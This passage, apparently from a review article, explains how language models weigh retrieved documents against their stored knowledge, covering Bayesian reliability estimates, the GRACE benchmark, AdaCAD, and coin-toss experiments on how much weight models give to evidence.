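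However, the factor varied greatly between questions. When a dog's hint was persuasive on a question, a friend's usually was too. A professor may know more about some subjects than others, but a dog knows nothing about any of them, so the variation depended more on the question than on the source. The regular pattern also doesn't show that the models were reasoning like Bayesians, because Guo and colleagues produced a similar pattern in a small artificial model by rewarding it for following hints, including hints from an uninformative source.

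Singh's memory system combined statements by Bayes' rule, which is the right formula, but its performance depended on accurate estimates of reliability. When it gave every statement the same reliability at first, it scored 67.1, below the 73.5 of a simpler system that always kept the latest statement. When Singh supplied reliabilities that matched how trustworthy the sources were, the Bayesian system scored 100 and the simpler one 74.3.

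### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

Many systems avoid making these estimates by following a rule their developers chose in advance, such as always trusting the document. Pham Van and Tran argue that no such rule can be best in every setting where a model is used, because the share of accurate documents varies between settings.

Call that share π. If a rule scores *S*(1) when every document is right and *S*(0) when every document is wrong, its average score is

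*S*(π) = π × *S*(1) + (1 − π) × *S*(0)

which is a straight line in π. The rule may examine the question and the document closely, as long as it doesn't take π into account.

Suppose a model's own answers are right 80% of the time, its errors are independent of the document's, and two wrong answers never match. The table shows the average score per 100 questions for three rules. As before, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0.

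| Share of documents that are right | Always follow the document | Always follow memory | Answer only when the two agree | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −50 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Each rule's score plots as a straight line against π. The best attainable score at each π is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve, one that bends upwards. Any single rule matches the best score over at most one range of π and falls below it elsewhere. Someone who knows π can always get the best score by choosing the rule that scores highest at that value.

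The argument assumes that only the share of correct documents changes between settings. If wrong documents on the open web are also more persuasive than wrong ones in a company's files, a rule's score need not vary linearly with that share. The argument is also compatible with using fixed rules where the share is stable and known, as in a vetted library of drug labels.

*Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write down what they know about a question, then read the documents with those notes in view. On real Google queries, the notes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.5% to 53.0% when the only document was right. When the right document came with nine others that were irrelevant or wrong, the notes raised accuracy from 31.1% to 41.9%. The notes protected the model from bad documents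 but also made it neglect good ones. Yuan and colleagues then trained models to reconcile the notes with the documents, omitting the notes from half the examples so that the models would learn to work without them. They report that this training made the models more robust to conflicts.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

A model's trust in a document could depend on how strongly the two disagree. A method called AdaCAD measures how much a document changes the model's next-token probabilities and amplifies the document's influence in proportion.

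AdaCAD's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, detects a conflict between a model and a document but doesn't show which is right. Suppose one model gives 4 g a probability of 90% before reading a leaflet and 3 g a probability of 90% afterwards, while another does the reverse. The divergence is the same in both cases, because swapping the "before" and "after" probabilities doesn't change it. Yet if the correct limit is 4 g, the first model was misled by its leaflet and the second was corrected. The model's confidence before it reads the document doesn't have this symmetry, which is why Wu and colleagues could use it to improve accuracy.

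Pham Van and Tran confirmed this with Llama 3.1 8B. When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model's unaided answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. In 267 cases where the facts were wrong but the model could answer correctly unaided, the model gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD. AdaCAD had the highest score of any method when the facts were right, so it is another rule that suits reliable documents.

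### GRACE and the value of a stated prior

These results come from GRACE, a benchmark that Pham Van and Tran built from questions about Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with a set of facts in four versions. One contains the correct facts, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces the needed facts with false ones, and one contains both the true and the false facts. One false version lists George Washington among the children of the musician Fela Kuti. The question and the model's unaided answer stay the same across versions, so differences in score must come from the supplied facts.

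They tested thirteen methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the ones that didn't need access to a model's internal probabilities on Qwen3.5-35B as well. No method did well both when the facts were right and when they were wrong. With Qwen, methods that followed the facts or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 per 100 questions when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that relied on memory first scored −8 and −2 when the facts were wrong, but only 40 and 1 when they were right.

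Pham Van and Tran's own system prompts the model six times for short notes from its stored knowledge about the question and the supplied facts. It repeats the prompt because a model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing. A small trained network then assigns each note a confidence score. The model reports separately what the supplied facts support and what its stored knowledge supports, and a classifier estimates the probability that each possible answer is right.

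Finally, the user states π, the share of contexts expected to be right. The classifier learned from data in which that share was 25%, so the system adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the context:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

If the classifier gave the context's answer a probability of 60% and the user expects 75% of contexts to be right, the odds that the answer is right rise from 1.5 to 13.5, which is a probability of 93%. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise gives no answer.

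Across the four versions, this system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. Pham Van and Tran also varied the share of contexts that were right and told the system that share each time. With Qwen, it beat the best competitor by about 26 points when 10% or 25% of contexts were right, and by 21 points when half were. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the context is already the best policy.

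It isn't clear how much of this came from the stated prior, because the competitors didn't know the true share and the system had other advantages. The notes contributed most, since removing them lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. Without them, Qwen rarely used what it knew once it had read something else. On questions it could answer unaided, it was right only 8.2% of the time when an ordinary prompt included wrong facts, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With the notes, this rose to 67.0%.

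The system did less well outside GRACE. On ClashEval's questions, it beat most methods, but with Llama its classifier assigned an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On legal questions about housing, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Qwen's unaided answers to these questions were wrong 60% of the time, so it often lacked the knowledge it needed to weigh against the document.

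Someone also has to choose a value for π, and a single value for the whole web would apply equally to regulators' pages and forum posts. A developer could instead estimate π separately for each kind of source by checking a sample of its pages.

### The evidence behind an answer

Two models can be equally confident in an answer but require different amounts of evidence to change it. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally probable, then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses. For them, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 50%. One more head raises the first figure to 60% but the second only to about 51%.

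In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight models give to earlier evidence when new evidence arrives. They showed each model 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as totals of heads and tails, then added 16 new tosses and recorded how far its estimate moved. An ideal reasoner would treat the old belief as worth 64 tosses in both cases. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the totals as worth 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

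The table shows selected results from asking models for the probability that the next toss would be heads. The last three models received a slightly different prompt.

| Model | Worth of 64 listed tosses | Worth of 64 summarised tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 63 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 39 |
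| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 |

When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated from the sum. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't keep a record of how much evidence supports an answer and have to recover it from the text each time. Writing out the totals makes that easy, but mistakes in the totals also carry over into the answer. When Qwen3.8-27B made a miscount that affected the result, it answered from the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases.

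When estimating the bias of a coin, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were close to the ideal. Claude reasoned briefly on almost every question, while Gemini mostly answered without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, handled lists well but gave summaries too little weight. These three are the only frontier models from late 2026 in any of these studies, and their task was much easier than judging a web page.

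One part of the experiment did involve testimony, from a source whose earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The source stated the probability of heads without saying how many tosses it had seen. On average, the three frontier models gave this report only about as much weight as one or two tosses. The right weight, however, depends on how well the observed tosses fit the report. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports 25%, and a wrong report would leave every bias equally probable. If 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the reader should be about 99% confident in the report. If 12 are heads, she should be only about 1% confident and should rely mostly on the tosses. The models may therefore have responded quite sensibly, even though the average weight seems far too low for a source that is right 95% of the time.

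The open models differed in how they reasoned about the report. Qwen3.8-27B used only the tosses in 54% of its answers. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B usually either ignored the report or averaged it with the tosses, using the source's accuracy as the weight. Unlike counts, which had one obvious calculation, testimony required the models to choose their own assumptions about the source.

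### Whether the reasoning has to match

A patient who asks a model for a dose limit needs the right figure, whether or not the model used Bayes' rule to find it. If a shortcut gave the same answers as an ideal reasoner in every situation, it would be just as useful to her.

A shortcut can do well on one test and fail on the next. When Pham Van and Tran ran Llama on ClashEval's questions, where 89% of the documents were wrong, the highest-scoring method never read the document and declined to answer 62% of the questions. It scored −9.5 overall, compared with −29.1 for their own system, but it did 53.9 points worse than their system on the unaltered documents. A tester who saw only the overall score would have chosen a method that couldn't learn from documents.

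The coin tosses show the same problem within a single model. Li, Wu and colleagues selected cases where a model gave almost the same estimate after a list as after a summary. In four of six models, 16 new tosses then moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In a fifth model, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the list. A model that answers "4 g" correctly may likewise drop that answer too easily, or hold on to it too long, when it reads a second leaflet.

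The whole pattern of answers therefore has to match as the evidence changes. A tester can check this without knowing how the model reaches its answers, by varying the share of right documents, the model's initial confidence, the reliability of the source and what the model reads next. Written reasoning can still help. A model could state how confident it was in 4 g before it read the leaflet, how often leaflets of that kind are right, and how common a mistake "3 g" is. This might improve its answer, as writing out the totals did for the coins, and it would let a pharmacist see which estimate was wrong.
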